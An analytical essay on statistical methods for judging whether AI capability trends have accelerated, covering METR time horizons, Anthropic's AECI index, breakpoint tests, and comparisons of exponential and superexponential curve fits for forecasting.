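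Opus 4.6's failures on short tasks made its fitted curve shallower, which lengthened its 50% horizon and shortened its 80% horizon, so the same error can move the two in opposite directions. If all models' curves had the same steepness, its 50% horizon would be about 8 hours 20 minutes, only 0.26 doublings above the 6.9-hour forecast instead of 0.79, though the older models' horizons would also change somewhat. Nguyen and Fithian found that a shared steepness predicted better than METR's standard method on 11 of 12 measures of accuracy, so much of the apparent difference in steepness between models is probably noise.

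The check can mislead in the other direction, too. METR's Thomas Kwa points out that doing better on very long tasks can lower a model's 80% horizon, because the extra successes flatten the fitted curve and reduce the predicted success rate on shorter tasks, even if the model did just as well on them. When Opus 4.5 came out, its 80% horizon was 27 minutes, below the 32 minutes of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, but that alone didn't show that Opus 4.5 was less reliable.

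The 80% horizon is also more sensitive to the choice of curve. For Opus 4.6, METR's alternative methods changed the 80% figure by up to a factor of two, compared with 1.5 for the 50% figure. *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* argues that METR's 80% horizons are about ten times too long, because tasks of the same length vary in difficulty and the hard ones reduce the horizon by more than the easy ones raise it. That error mostly raises the whole trend by about the same factor, so correcting it would change forecast dates by no more than about a year.

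### Cotra's forecast and its revision

In the dispute over Opus 4.5, the commentator gave a new measurement too little weight. Ajeya Cotra, by contrast, changed her forecast a great deal after Opus 4.6. On 14 January 2026, she had published a median forecast of 24 hours for the end of the year. On 5 March, she withdrew it and guessed that the figure would be over 100 hours, if METR could measure it.

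Cotra's reasons were Opus 4.6's horizon and the 14 of 19 long tasks it had solved at least once. The count doesn't require fitting a curve, but it comes from the same test runs as the horizon, so it isn't independent confirmation. It also isn't strong evidence against the old trend, because a model with a 7-hour horizon should succeed in about 40% of its attempts at 12-hour tasks, and with several attempts at each task it could easily solve most of them at least once. She also cited evidence from outside the suite, such as AI agents that had written a web browser and a C compiler, projects that would take a person weeks or months.

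She was right to withdraw the 24-hour median because the January forecast was already low, not because Opus 4.6 was a large surprise. The forecast implied a doubling time of about 174 days, starting from Opus 4.5's original 4 hours 49 minutes and reaching 24 hours by the end of 2026. Two weeks later, METR's revised suite gave a doubling time of 131 days for models since 2023. Even if Opus 4.6's true horizon had been 5.3 hours, the bottom of its interval, a doubling time of 151 days, longer than METR's 131, would have been enough to reach 24 hours by December.

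The move to more than 100 hours requires much stronger assumptions. Starting from 12 hours in February, the horizon would have to double every 107 days, but adding Opus 4.6 to the seven-model line only shortens its doubling time from 139 days to 133.

| Forecast for the end of 2026 | Longest 50% horizon |
|---|---|
| Cotra, January median | 24 h |
| Line up to Opus 4.5 | 36 h |
| Same line refitted with Opus 4.6 | 45 h |
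| Cotra, March | over 100 h |

If the work-week tasks Faisal describes correspond to a 50% horizon of 40 hours for GPT-6 Astra, Cotra's January median was 0.7 doublings too low, although 40 hours was about her 80th percentile. Her March forecast is at least 1.3 doublings higher than the measurement. Closing that gap would take almost five months at the latest doubling time of 3.6 months, but only six weeks of the year remained when Kinniment and colleagues published METR's November update. The March forecast will have been too high unless a newer model turns out to be far ahead of Astra.

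The two trend lines are closer to the result than either of Cotra's forecasts, and their predictions are similar with or without Opus 4.6. The comparison is not exact, because her revised guess was about tasks like those in the old suite, and the new suite contains different ones. She also doubted that time horizons would mean much at several weeks of work, since people can usually split projects that long into shorter pieces. In January she had separately forecast that the best ECI score would rise from 154 to 169 by the end of the year. GPT-6 Astra's 166 is close to that path, so on this index the year's progress has been much less surprising than it looked in March.

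## Testing whether the slope has changed

Most residuals from 2025 and early 2026 are positive, which could mean the trend has become steeper. To test this, analysts fit two connected lines instead of one and compare their slopes.

### The two-piece fit

A two-piece linear fit lets the trend bend once, at a date k called the breakpoint:

y = a + b·x + c·max(0, x − k)

Here y is capability, either the logarithm of a time horizon or an index score, and x is the release date. The slope is b before the breakpoint, where the last term is zero, and b + c after it. The slope ratio is the late slope divided by the early one, so a ratio of 2 means progress is twice as fast after the breakpoint.

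If only one model follows the breakpoint, the last term is zero for all the others. The fit can then choose whatever c makes the line pass exactly through the new point, at no cost to the fit elsewhere. The new model has a leverage of 1, the highest possible, and its residual after the refit is zero however bad the measurement was. If the model comes out g years after the breakpoint and r above the early line, then

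slope ratio = 1 + r / (b · g)

Model G came out four months after F and one doubling above a line of 3 doublings a year. With the breakpoint at F, the ratio is 1 + 1/(3 × 1/3), or 2. Earlier breakpoints give smaller ratios:

| Fit to models A to G | Models after the breakpoint | Leverage of G | Early slope | Late slope | Slope ratio | Latest doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One straight line | | 0.46 | 3.32 | 3.32 | 1 | 3.6 months |
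| Breakpoint at D | 3 | 0.69 | 2.60 | 4.04 | 1.55 | 3.0 months |
| Breakpoint at E | 2 | 0.82 | 2.89 | 4.39 | 1.52 | 2.7 months |
| Breakpoint at F | 1 | 1.00 | 3.00 | 6.00 | 2.00 | 2.0 months |

The same seven measurements give current doubling times ranging from 2.0 to 3.6 months. The estimate in the last row is also very imprecise. G's measurement error is about 1.1 doublings, which over only four months becomes an error of 3.3 doublings a year in the late slope. The 95% interval runs from a slightly negative slope, which would mean no growth, to a doubling time of just under a month.

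### Choosing the breakpoint after seeing the data

The usual test divides c by its standard error. For the three breakpoints in the table, this gives 2.2, 1.8 and 2.9. With so few models, the 5% threshold is 2.8, so only the break at F passes. But G was also 2.9 standard deviations above the old line's forecast, ignoring G's extra measurement error. When only one point comes after the break, testing for a new slope is the same as testing whether that point is surprising, so the slope test adds no evidence.

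The threshold of 2.8 also assumes that the analyst chose the breakpoint in advance. In practice, people look for a break because the newest model looks high, then put the breakpoint just before it. A simple correction for three attempts raises the threshold to about 4, which G does not reach. When the analyst searches most of a long series for the best breakpoint, standard tables raise the threshold for one coefficient from about 2 to about 3.

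*End-of-Sample Instability Tests*, by the econometrician Donald Andrews (2003), presents a test for cases with very few observations after a suspected break. The test measures how badly the old line fits those new points, then calculates the same statistic for every run of the same number of consecutive earlier points. If the new points fit worse than nearly all of those runs, something has probably changed. The test doesn't require normally distributed errors and works even with one new point.

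The test needs many old models. With six old models and one new one, the new model will have the largest error one time in seven by luck alone, so the result can't be significant at the 5% level. Reaching that level takes at least 19 old models. The test also assumes that the old and new errors come from the same distribution, which is doubtful when the newest model is the hardest to measure. Even a significant result wouldn't show whether the slope had changed or the level had jumped once. A second, later model would help distinguish the two, because it should be farther above the old trend than the first if the slope has increased, but about equally far above it if the level jumped once.

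### Anthropic's index and Claude Mythos Preview

In April 2026, Anthropic applied a two-piece fit to its own models. It introduced the method, along with the AECI, in its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, a report on the new model's abilities and risks. A slope ratio near 2 mattered because Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for AI that speeds up AI research enough to compress two years of progress into one.

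To build the index, Anthropic started from Epoch's code for the ECI and combined Epoch's public data with its own results. The combined data cover about 300 models, mostly from Epoch, and hundreds of benchmarks, mostly internal. Few benchmarks and models link the internal and public data, so AECI scores aren't comparable with public ECI scores. Anthropic fixed the scale by giving Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, a score of 130.

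Anthropic fits the trend to each model's best configuration and drops any model that doesn't set a record, a filter that favours lucky measurements. This leaves few points, but Anthropic argued that the old trend had been steady enough for a real departure to be visible. It tried a breakpoint at each of the three models before Mythos Preview and got slope ratios from 1.86 to 4.3.

*Over eight months of progress in two*, an analysis of the Mythos Preview results, gives the slopes behind the lowest and highest ratios. With the breakpoint at Opus 4.5, the slope rises from 15.5 to 28.8 AECI points a year. With the breakpoint at Opus 4.6, it rises from 15.7 to 67.4, but Mythos Preview is the only model on the late segment. Because Mythos Preview is on the late segment in all three fits, the three ratios are not independent evidence.

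The highest ratio also depends heavily on release dates. When Anthropic released Opus 4.7 later in April, it reported a slope of 13.6 points a year for the eight frontier models up to Opus 4.6, and put Mythos Preview 5.8 points above the trend line. (Anthropic refits the whole index when it adds models, so scores and slopes shift a little between reports.) Mythos Preview came out 61 days after Opus 4.6, so the formula gives a ratio of about 3.6. With the same score, the ratio would have been 2.4 if Anthropic had announced the model a month later, and 7.0 if it had done so a month earlier.

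### How uncertain the score was

Most of the benchmarks in the AECI are too easy for Mythos Preview, and small errors in a score matter more as the score approaches the maximum. Going from 95% to 96% raises the implied capability almost six times as much as going from 50% to 51%. Anthropic called the shortage of hard benchmarks a bottleneck and described the model's error bars as "quite large".

To calculate those error bars, Anthropic refitted the index 100 times, each time on a random 80% of the benchmarks, and took the middle 95% of the scores. These bars are too narrow to show how much the score would change with a new set of benchmarks, because any two subsamples share most of their benchmarks and so give similar results. For a simple average, the standard deviation across random 80% subsamples is √(0.2/0.8), or half, of the true standard error. The index isn't a simple average, but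 its bars should probably be about twice as wide.

In June, Anthropic gave the best-scoring version of Mythos Preview 158.9 points, with an interval from 156.2 to 162.8. If we hold the early line fixed and vary the score across that interval, the ratio of 3.6 becomes a range from 2.4 to 5.3. With an interval twice as wide, the range is 1.2 to 7.0. The score was good evidence that Mythos Preview was above the old trend, but it hardly constrained the new slope.

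Anthropic also ran ablations, in which it removed families of benchmarks and groups of models, and reported that the slope ratio stayed relatively stable. In a separate walk-forward check, it refitted the whole index, not just the trend line, at each past release date. But it did not give the slope ratios for those dates, so readers can't tell how often the method would have raised a false alarm.

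Anthropic's largest worry was the choice of benchmarks. A different reasonable selection could have made Mythos Preview look stronger or weaker. Removing benchmarks from the existing set can't fully test this, because the set contains only benchmarks Anthropic had chosen to track. Anthropic also said it didn't know whether later models would continue the steeper trend.

### Why Anthropic did not credit AI

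A steeper slope doesn't show what caused it. Anthropic accepted that its trend had bent upward but gave four reasons for thinking that AI had not doubled the pace of its research:

- It interviewed the researchers behind the gains it could identify, and they had made the advances without significant help from AI. Anthropic considers this its most direct evidence, but most of the details are secret.
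- The slope up to Mythos Preview reflects work done with earlier models. Any acceleration from Mythos Preview itself would appear only in its successors.
- Technical staff estimated that Mythos Preview made them about four times as productive as they would be without AI, but research also needs computing power to test ideas at scale. Anthropic put the overall speedup below 2.
- In the first weeks of internal use, staff credited the model with several major research contributions. On closer examination, these were real but smaller than they had seemed.

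The third reason depends on how strongly research progress responds to productivity. Anthropic staff reported a fourfold productivity gain in an informal opt-in poll with 130 responses. Anthropic estimated that doubling the pace of progress would take about ten times that gain, or roughly 40-fold. If progress grows as a fixed power of productivity, that power is about 0.19, and a fourfold gain speeds up progress by a factor of 1.3. Ryan Greenblatt estimated that a fourfold gain would speed up progress by a factor of about 1.75, which implies a power of 0.40. A 5.6-fold gain would then be enough to double the pace. A better estimate of the slope can't settle this disagreement about the effect of productivity.

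### The model that was left out

Opus 4.7 came out nine days after Mythos Preview and scored only 1.0 point above the earlier trend. It scored below Mythos Preview, so it set no record and could not change the slope ratio. Including it anyway, with the early line held fixed and the breakpoint at Opus 4.6, lowers the ratio from 3.6 to 2.3.

The filter may have excluded the best evidence that the underlying pace had not changed. In *Opus 4.7 Part 1*, Mowshowitz took Opus 4.7's position on the trend line as a sign that Mythos Preview was above the line because it was a larger model. On this view, Anthropic's new model size raised the level of capability once, while models of the old size kept improving at the old rate.

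Opus 4.7 may instead show little about the frontier, since a company can release a smaller, cheaper model at any time. It also may not be independent of Mythos Preview. A reader of *Over eight months of progress in two* suggested that Anthropic might have trained Opus 4.7 partly on Mythos Preview's outputs, in which case the larger model could have kept the Opus series on trend. The reader wondered whether Opus 5 might then fail to improve for lack of good training data.

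I think the first reading explains the April data better, but the filter is still reasonable for tracking how capable the best model is. It would be a mistake, though, to treat a change in the frontier's slope as a change in the speed of research. The two models were 4.8 points apart at almost the same date, which is more than four months of progress at the old rate. When model sizes differ that much in score, a line through one or two record-setting models mostly reflects which size was released last.

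### What the later models showed

Four more Claude models had AECI scores or assessments by September, starting with Opus 4.8 in May.

| Model | Month (2026) | AECI | 95% interval | Counted as a record? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview, best version | April | 158.9 | 156.2 to 162.8 | yes |
| Opus 4.8 | May | 155.5 | | no |
| Mythos 5 | June | 161.3 | 157.3 to 165.4 | yes |
| Opus 5 | July | 162.1 | 158.0 to 167.3 | no |

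The score for Opus 4.8 comes from only 11 evaluations. On those evaluations, Anthropic scored Opus 4.7 at 154.1 and Mythos Preview at 158.3. Opus 4.8's score was again close to the old trend and did not change the slope ratios.

Mythos 5 was the first real test of the April break, because it was the second model above the old line to set a record. If the slope had risen to about 48 points a year, as the ratio of 3.6 implies, a model released two months after Mythos Preview should have scored about 8 points higher, compared with 2.3 points at the old slope. Mythos 5 scored 2.4 points higher. Anthropic concluded that the old trend had continued, "simply shifted up" by the Mythos Preview jump, and that the result was inconsistent with compounding acceleration.

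This is strong evidence against the highest ratios, since a gain of 8 points would have put Mythos 5 at 167, above its interval. It's weaker evidence against the lowest ratio, because the expected gain at 28.8 points a year was 4.8 points, which would have put Mythos 5 at 163.7, well inside the interval.

Opus 5 then scored higher than Mythos 5, but Anthropic kept it out of the fit because the two scores were statistically indistinguishable. In June, Anthropic had counted Mythos 5 as a record even though its interval overlapped heavily with Mythos Preview's. Leaving out Opus 5 probably didn't hide an acceleration, because its lead of 0.8 points was less than the old trend would add in a month. But the rule for which models count should stay the same. Checking whether intervals overlap is also a poor way to compare two models, because their scores may share much of the same error. *Updating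 the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model* (Barry, 2026) describes a method that allows direct comparisons for the public ECI.

Opus 5 was also the first Opus model above the old trend, so the reader's fear that the series had stalled was wrong. Anthropic did not see a further change in slope but called the evidence inconclusive.

In September, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5.1 described the model's ability to speed up the company's research as in line with current trends. *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1*, a review of that card, places the model's AECI score on the "Mythos-era trend". That trend already includes the jump from Mythos Preview, so a model on it shows no new acceleration, but it can still be well above the trend from before April.

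METR estimated in November that AECI scores had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025. Most of that speedup could come from the single jump that Anthropic describes. With many evenly spaced models and an underlying slope of 13.6 points a year, a jump of 5.8 points halfway through a one-year window would make the late slope about 1.5 times the early one if the two lines have to meet, and 1.6 times if they don't. A lasting increase in slope would also fit METR's estimate.

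Outsiders can't easily settle the matter because, as METR disclosed, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Mowshowitz (2026) cites METR's estimate to object to Anthropic's conclusion that its next model, Mythos 5.2, had not crossed the company's threshold for automated research.

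### A forecast of monthly doubling

*Over eight months of progress in two* also gives an example of extending a slope that rests mainly on one model. It starts from the ratio of 4.28, which means that the two months between Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview contained 8.6 months of normal progress. If time horizons double every three months, that is about 2.86 doublings, which would take the horizon from 12 hours for Opus 4.6 to 87 hours for Mythos Preview.

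The author then took roughly the middle of Anthropic's range, a speedup of three, which shortens the doubling time from three months to one. Seven more doublings by the end of 2026 would give a horizon of 11,136 hours, or more than five years of 40-hour weeks. By mid-2027, AI would be able to do 300-year tasks.

Each step adds uncertainty. The later AECI figures imply about 7.1 months of progress instead of 8.6, which lowers the 87 hours to 62. Using the two ends of Opus 4.6's interval instead of its central estimate gives a range of 38 to 480 hours. The count of seven doublings matters even more. Almost nine months of 2026 remained when Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, and doubling every month through the end of the year would have given tasks nearly 19 years long.

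The author did not present this as a prediction. They called the numbers extremely uncertain, thought Mythos Preview was probably an outlier, and described monthly doubling as unlikely but worth examining. They also noted that Anthropic could easily have announced the model earlier or later, and that a temporary increase in training compute might explain the jump.

The best AECI score fell short of the scenario within four months. At three times the old slope, it should have reached about 170 in July, but Opus 5 scored 162.1, with an upper limit of 167.3. The scenario's year-end time horizon is also too high, by about eight doublings if GPT-6 Astra's work week corresponds to a 50% horizon of 40 hours. At Kinniment and colleagues' doubling time of 3.6 months, closing that gap would take almost two and a half years. The tasks and the company are different, but neither difference is likely to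 account for a 280-fold gap.

But progress continued. In November, METR (2026) judged Mythos 5.2 a substantial step above Fable 5.1 on tasks with checkable results, but thought it unlikely that the model could fully automate AI research. An improvement this large is compatible with a doubling time of three or four months, so a one-month doubling time isn't needed to explain it.

### The break in 2024

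The case for an earlier acceleration is much stronger. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* puts a breakpoint in April 2024, after which the best ECI score rose 90% faster. METR's time horizons show a 40% acceleration in October 2024. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) later fitted different trends, including ones that bend smoothly, to four measures of capability and compared how well each trend predicted data left out of the fit. Three of the four measures showed strong evidence of acceleration. Epoch attributes this to reasoning models, which are trained to work through a problem step by step before answering.

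The main advantage of the 2024 break is the number of models that came after it. Suppose models come out four months apart, each with a measurement error of half a doubling, and the early line and the breakpoint are known exactly. The standard error of the late slope is then:

| Models after the breakpoint | Standard error of the late slope (doublings a year) |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1.50 |
| 2 | 0.67 |
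| 3 | 0.40 |
| 10 | 0.08 |

With ten late models, no single model determines the slope, and a one-off jump looks different from a lasting change. The exact date of the change remains uncertain. Epoch's two breakpoints are six months apart, and the earlier one falls before September 2024, when OpenAI released its first reasoning model.

A single company can also cause a break in the industry's frontier. In November 2026, nostalgebraist argued in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* that the 2024 break came from OpenAI, whose models began improving faster and took over the frontier. Anthropic's models showed no such change until late 2025. Each company's slope roughly doubled once, so the industry's pace did not double twice to reach four times the original. Anthropic's break also appears in the public ECI, so the company's choice of internal benchmarks is less likely to have created it.

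On this account, Anthropic's acceleration could be due to the late arrival of large-scale reinforcement learning for reasoning rather than to AI helping with research. The timing fits this explanation, but better coding agents arrived in the same period, so AI help could also have contributed.

Pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text before any reinforcement learning, could also help separate the causes. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) includes Anthropic's record of this loss. An acceleration that came only from reinforcement learning should steepen the AECI trend but leave the loss trend unchanged, while better or larger pretraining should affect both. Neither pattern would show whether people or AI had made the improvements.

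A bend can also come from the scale. *General capability* (Lewis, 2026) argues that no measure of AI capability has units that always represent the same amount of improvement. If a point on the AECI means less progress near the top of the scale than lower down, steady progress will look like acceleration. This is a particular concern for Mythos Preview because few benchmarks set the scale at its level. It's less of a concern for the 2024 break, which appears both in the ECI and in time horizons measured in hours of human work. The two estimates of the break's size differ by more than a factor of two, though.

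## Choosing between exponential and superexponential curves

A two-piece fit lets the trend bend once. A superexponential curve keeps bending after the last measurement, so it gives much earlier dates for distant milestones than a straight line does. The superexponential curve and the straight line can be almost impossible to tell apart over the range of models METR has tested.

### The candidate curves

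In these formulas, y is the base-2 logarithm of the time horizon and x is the release date in years since some starting date.

| Curve | Formula | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Exponential | y = a + b·x | constant |
| Quadratic | y = a + b·x + c·x² | keeps shrinking if c is positive |
| Power law | y = a + b·x^k | shrinks if k is above 1, grows if k is below 1 |
| Hyperbola | y = a − k·log₂(T − x) | shrinks to zero at date T |
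| Saturating | y = L + (U − L) / (1 + e^(−r·(x − m))) | shrinks until date m, then grows |

The power law here applies to the logarithm of the horizon and reduces to the straight line when k = 1. The hyperbola reaches infinity at date T. The saturating curve is S-shaped and levels off at U.

Forecasters often describe superexponential growth by letting each doubling take a fixed fraction less time than the one before. If the next doubling takes 4 months and each later one takes 10% less, the total time for infinitely many doublings is still finite:

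4 + 3.6 + 3.24 + … = 4 / 0.1 = 40 months

This is the hyperbola from the table, with k at about 6.6. (With k = 1, each doubling takes half as long as the last.) The end date depends heavily on the shrinkage, which is hard to see in the early data:

| Each doubling is shorter by | Doublings in the first year | Time for 20 doublings | Horizon becomes infinite after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 3.0 | 80 months | never |
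| 5% | 3.2 | 51 months | 80 months |
| 10% | 3.4 | 35 months | 40 months |
| 20% | 4.1 | 20 months | 20 months |

After a year, the 5% and 10% curves are only 0.2 doublings apart, less than half the measurement error for a typical model, but their end dates are more than three years apart.

### What one high point does to a quadratic

In the example with ten old points exactly on a line of 3 doublings a year, an eleventh model is one doubling above the line. Adding it changes a fitted quadratic much more than a fitted line.

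| | Old line | Refitted line | Refitted quadratic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current doubling time | 4.0 months | 3.7 months | 2.9 months |
| Height above the old trend two years later | 0 | 0.8 doublings | 4.5 doublings |
| Wait for 8 doublings | 32.0 months | 28.6 months | 18.6 months |

Two years after the surprising measurement, the quadratic predicts a horizon 23 times as long as the old trend does, while the refitted line predicts one 1.7 times as long. All of the quadratic's curvature comes from that one measurement. Fitting it closely also lowers the quadratic's growth rate at the start of the record to 2.4 doublings a year, although the old points rise at exactly 3.

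If the eleventh model had been one doubling low instead, the quadratic would give a current doubling time of 6.3 months and predict that horizons will peak about 26 months later and then shrink. That forecast would have as much evidence behind it as the accelerating one, although few people would publish it.

Errors shared by several recent models can also create curvature. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) describes one such error, a regularization mistake. In the earlier example where such a mistake made the last three of 11 horizons too long, a quadratic would give a doubling time of 3.4 months. A straight line would give 3.8 months, and the true value is 4.0. The quadratic's forecast for two years later would be 2.2 doublings too high.

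### Scores for comparing curves

A quadratic always fits the data at least as well as a line, because it can become a line by setting c to zero. Model-selection scores therefore penalise extra parameters. Two common ones are the Akaike information criterion (AIC) and the Bayesian information criterion (BIC):

AIC = 2p − 2 ln L

BIC = p · ln n − 2 ln L

L is the likelihood of the data under the best-fitting version of the curve, p is the number of fitted parameters, and n is the number of data points. Lower scores are better. AIC estimates how well a curve would predict fresh data of the same kind, while BIC approximates how probable the curve is, assuming all the candidates were equally probable beforehand. With 11 points, an extra parameter adds a penalty of 2 under AIC and 2.4 under BIC. AIC's penalty is too small when data are scarce, so a corrected version, AICc, adds 2p(p + 1) / (n −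 p − 1).

Analysts use Akaike weights to express a comparison between curves as shares that sum to 1. A curve that scores Δ worse than the best curve gets e^(−Δ/2) times the best curve's weight.

A leave-one-out score measures how well a curve predicts each data point when fitted to all the others. It has no explicit penalty for flexibility, but a curve that is too flexible scores badly because it fits the noise in the other points.

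These scores disagree about the 11-point example:

| Score | Line | Quadratic |
|---|---|---|
| Weight from AIC | 0.16 | 0.84 |
| Weight from BIC | 0.19 | 0.81 |
| Weight from AICc | 0.49 | 0.51 |
| Sum of squared leave-one-out errors (lower is better) | 1.34 | 1.49 |

An analyst could honestly report strong support for acceleration, no preference, or a slight preference for the straight line. All four calculations treat the newest measurement as no less precise than the others, which favours the quadratic if that measurement is the noisiest.

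Even if one curve clearly fit better, it would only be the best description of the period with data. The refitted line and quadratic are 0.26 doublings apart at the newest model's date, but almost 3.8 doublings apart two years later. If a single new measurement were as imprecise as the one for Opus 4.6, it would have to come about 14 months after the newest model for the gap between the curves to reach two standard deviations. Walk-forward checks test extrapolation more directly, but a dozen frontier models allow only a few.

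### Four shapes fitted to METR's data

Jonas Moss made the most thorough comparison of trend shapes in *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, from February 2026. Moss replaced METR's two separate fits with a single Bayesian model. Like the ECI, the model draws on item response theory, but it applies it to individual tasks rather than whole benchmarks. Average task difficulty rises linearly with the logarithm of the time humans need, but tasks of the same length can differ in difficulty. Moss tried four shapes for the trend in AI ability by release date.

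Leave-one-out scores for the four shapes differed by at most about 6 points in total, over thousands of task results, and their predicted success rates were almost equally accurate. (The Bayesian version of the score adds up the logarithms of the probabilities that the model assigned to the left-out results.) The forecasts were much further apart. The table gives the average date at which the 50% horizon passes each milestone, with 95% intervals:

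| Trend in ability | One month | 125 years |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line | Sept 2028 (Mar 2028 to May 2029) | July 2032 (June 2031 to Oct 2033) |
| Quadratic | Nov 2027 (Mar 2027 to Oct 2028) | Dec 2029 (July 2028 to Mar 2032) |
| Power law | Jan 2028 (May 2027 to Jan 2029) | June 2030 (Dec 2028 to Jan 2033) |
| Saturating | almost never | almost never |

The straight line and the quadratic are 10 months apart at the nearer milestone and 31 months apart at the farther one. The two milestones are about ten and a half doublings apart, which takes 46 months on the straight line and 25 on the quadratic. (The dates shouldn't be compared with METR's forecasts for a month of 167 working hours. At Moss's doubling time of 4.3 months, they imply a month several times that long.)

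The true uncertainty is larger, because Moss treated the human task times as exact. The data were even less informative about the hyperbola, which has a finite end date, and left the probability distribution for that date practically unchanged. The power law's exponent came out above 1, which is evidence against a slowing trend, at least within that family of curves.

A METR researcher replied that data going back to 2019 should favour a straight line or a slightly superexponential power law. Moss then refitted the curves to all the models from both versions of METR's suite, and the scores came even closer, to within about 3 points of each other. The older models added a visible kink that no smooth curve fit well. Korenblit, a data science student, compared a straight line with a version that allowed an abrupt break in early 2024. The version with the break got 64% of the weight, which Korenblit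 called "a lean, not a clear win".

Leave-one-out scores of this kind are also a weak test of the trend. They usually drop one task result at a time, and an AI model's hundreds of other results still indicate its ability, so the score mostly measures how well the statistical model predicts individual tasks. Leaving out whole AI models, especially the latest ones, would be a harder test.

### METR's case for the exponential

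In its original work, METR preferred the exponential, reporting that it fitted models released from 2019 to March 2025 much better than a hyperbola or a linear trend. The linear trend here adds the same number of hours every year, so it isn't a straight line on a logarithmic plot. The exponential already explained about 96% of the variation in log horizons among only 12 frontier models, which left little for another parameter to explain.

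METR also rejected a logistic curve, which looks exponential at first and then levels off at a ceiling. It saw no sign of slowing, and without one, small changes in the data can greatly change the fitted ceiling. When the horizon has reached a fifth of its ceiling, a logistic curve is only 0.32 doublings below the exponential it started from, well within the measurement error for one model. Growth could therefore be about to level off at five times today's horizon without the latest measurement showing it, so the data, which can't confirm a superexponential curve, can't rule out a plateau either.

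This case for the exponential is weaker than it was in March 2025, because the comparison ended before o3. It is still good evidence against a hyperbola that was already steepening before 2025, but it can't show whether the trend bent later.

### Measuring AI against human reliability

The best statistical result for a hyperbola comes from a different measure. METR's 50% threshold is the same for every task length, but METR's human testers also failed more often on longer tasks. *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* therefore fits one logistic curve to the human results and one to each AI model's results, and finds the task length at which they cross. On shorter tasks, the AI model is more reliable than the testers. If the chance of success on a task of length t is σ(α − β·log₂ t), the curves cross at

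log₂ t = (α_AI − α_human) / (β_AI − β_human)

GPT-5's 50% horizon was 137 minutes and the human testers' was 98. But GPT-5's success rate fell faster with task length, so the testers were more reliable on tasks longer than about 4.5 hours. That crossover length is GPT-5's human-relative horizon. Across models, the human-relative horizon doubled every 1.9 months, compared with 6.8 months for METR's 50% horizon. It becomes infinite if a model's β, the rate at which success falls with task length, drops to the human value, because the denominator in its formula reaches zero. Using AIC with the small-sample correction, the hyperbola had a weight of 0.99 for the human-relative horizon. For METR's 50% horizon, the hyperbola had a weight of 0.45 and the exponential 0.55.

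Much of the faster growth follows from the formula. β was 0.58 for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max and 0.38 for the testers. With those values fixed, each doubling of the 50% horizon lengthens the human-relative horizon by 0.58 / (0.58 − 0.38), or 2.9 doublings. A doubling time of 6.8 months then becomes 2.3 months without any acceleration.

Claude Opus 4.5 shows how sensitive the human-relative horizon is to β. Its β was 0.40, which gave a horizon of 444 billion minutes, or more than 800,000 years, compared with 440 minutes for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. The post warns against taking this figure literally. With the same 50% horizon and a β of 0.45, the curves would cross at about 1,700 hours. A few failures on short tasks can change β by more than 0.05, and METR's regularization mistake, still uncorrected at the time, was making β too low. If all AI models share the same steepness, as METR assumed when it got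 better predictions, the denominator never shrinks and the human-relative horizon also grows exponentially.

The human curve is just as uncertain, since METR doubts that its testers had enough incentive to finish long tasks. The fitted curve puts their success rate on 16-hour tasks at 22%. If better-motivated people would succeed on 50%, the figure for Opus 4.5 falls from 800,000 years to 36 minutes, slightly below GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's. The projected end date moves much less, from September to December 2026, or to April 2027 if people would succeed on 80%. But it moves so little because each projection fits the same kind of curve. The AIC results also depend on which models are included, according to the post, which left out GPT-2 and GPT-3.

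### Verdicts that changed with each release

In April 2025, the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind *AI 2027*, gave exponential and superexponential growth equal weight in its timelines. o3 came out that month and was well above METR's trend, as expected if growth were superexponential.

GPT-5 was much closer to the trend in August, and sceptics of the superexponential became more confident. *Jacob Hilton's Shortform* argued that it was unreasonable to put more than about 5% of the weight on a superexponential fit to the existing measurements. The recent models above the old trend were all reasoning models, and companies were rapidly expanding reinforcement learning from a low base. Once reinforcement learning used a large share of the computing budget, it would no longer be able to grow faster than the budget. Hilton also thought that AI was contributing too little to research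 to steepen the trend, and that training a system with twice the horizon should take about twice the compute, because feedback comes half as often. Exponential growth in compute would then produce exponential growth in horizons.

Hilton recommended forecasting with a straight line fitted to a past period as long as the forecast period, so a one-year forecast would use the last year of data and a five-year forecast would use the last five. Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project mostly agreed about the data, but replied that the group's reasons for a superexponential curve were conceptual. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research also used a constant doubling time, 170 days, which put 80% reliability on month-long tasks four years away. However, Greenblatt thought horizons might be growing much faster than exponentially by then.

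In AXRP's January 2026 podcast interview, *David Rein on METR Time Horizons*, METR's David Rein still favoured an exponential, now with a doubling time of four months. He called this a very low-confidence guess and described fitting piecewise lines to 10 or 15 points as "pretty sketchy".

Opus 4.6 followed in February. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) shortened its estimates of the current doubling time from 5.5 months to 4 and 4.5 months, citing the new models and METR's revised suite. Partly as a result, Daniel Kokotajlo moved his median date for fully automated coding from late 2029 to mid-2028. Greenblatt went further, writing in Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* that 50% horizons were already "well into the superexponential progress".

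The forecasters had other reasons for changing their minds, but the horizons alone couldn't justify a new conclusion about the curve's shape each time. Even the ten months from Opus 4.5 to GPT-6 Astra are too short to tell the two shapes apart. If one curve doubles every four months and the other starts at that rate but takes 10% less time for each successive doubling, they end up only 0.23 doublings apart over that period.

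Mathematics may be a better place to look for superexponential growth. The OpenAI researcher Noam Brown estimated how long problems from successive benchmarks would take an expert: about five seconds for grade-school problems, a minute for harder school problems, 10 minutes for the qualifying exam of the US olympiad, and 100 minutes for the International Mathematical Olympiad. AI mastered these about a year apart, so the horizon grew roughly tenfold a year. Based on that rate, Brown expected AI to solve a Millennium Prize Problem, one of seven problems with a million-dollar prize, in perhaps 2028, but AI solved one much sooner.

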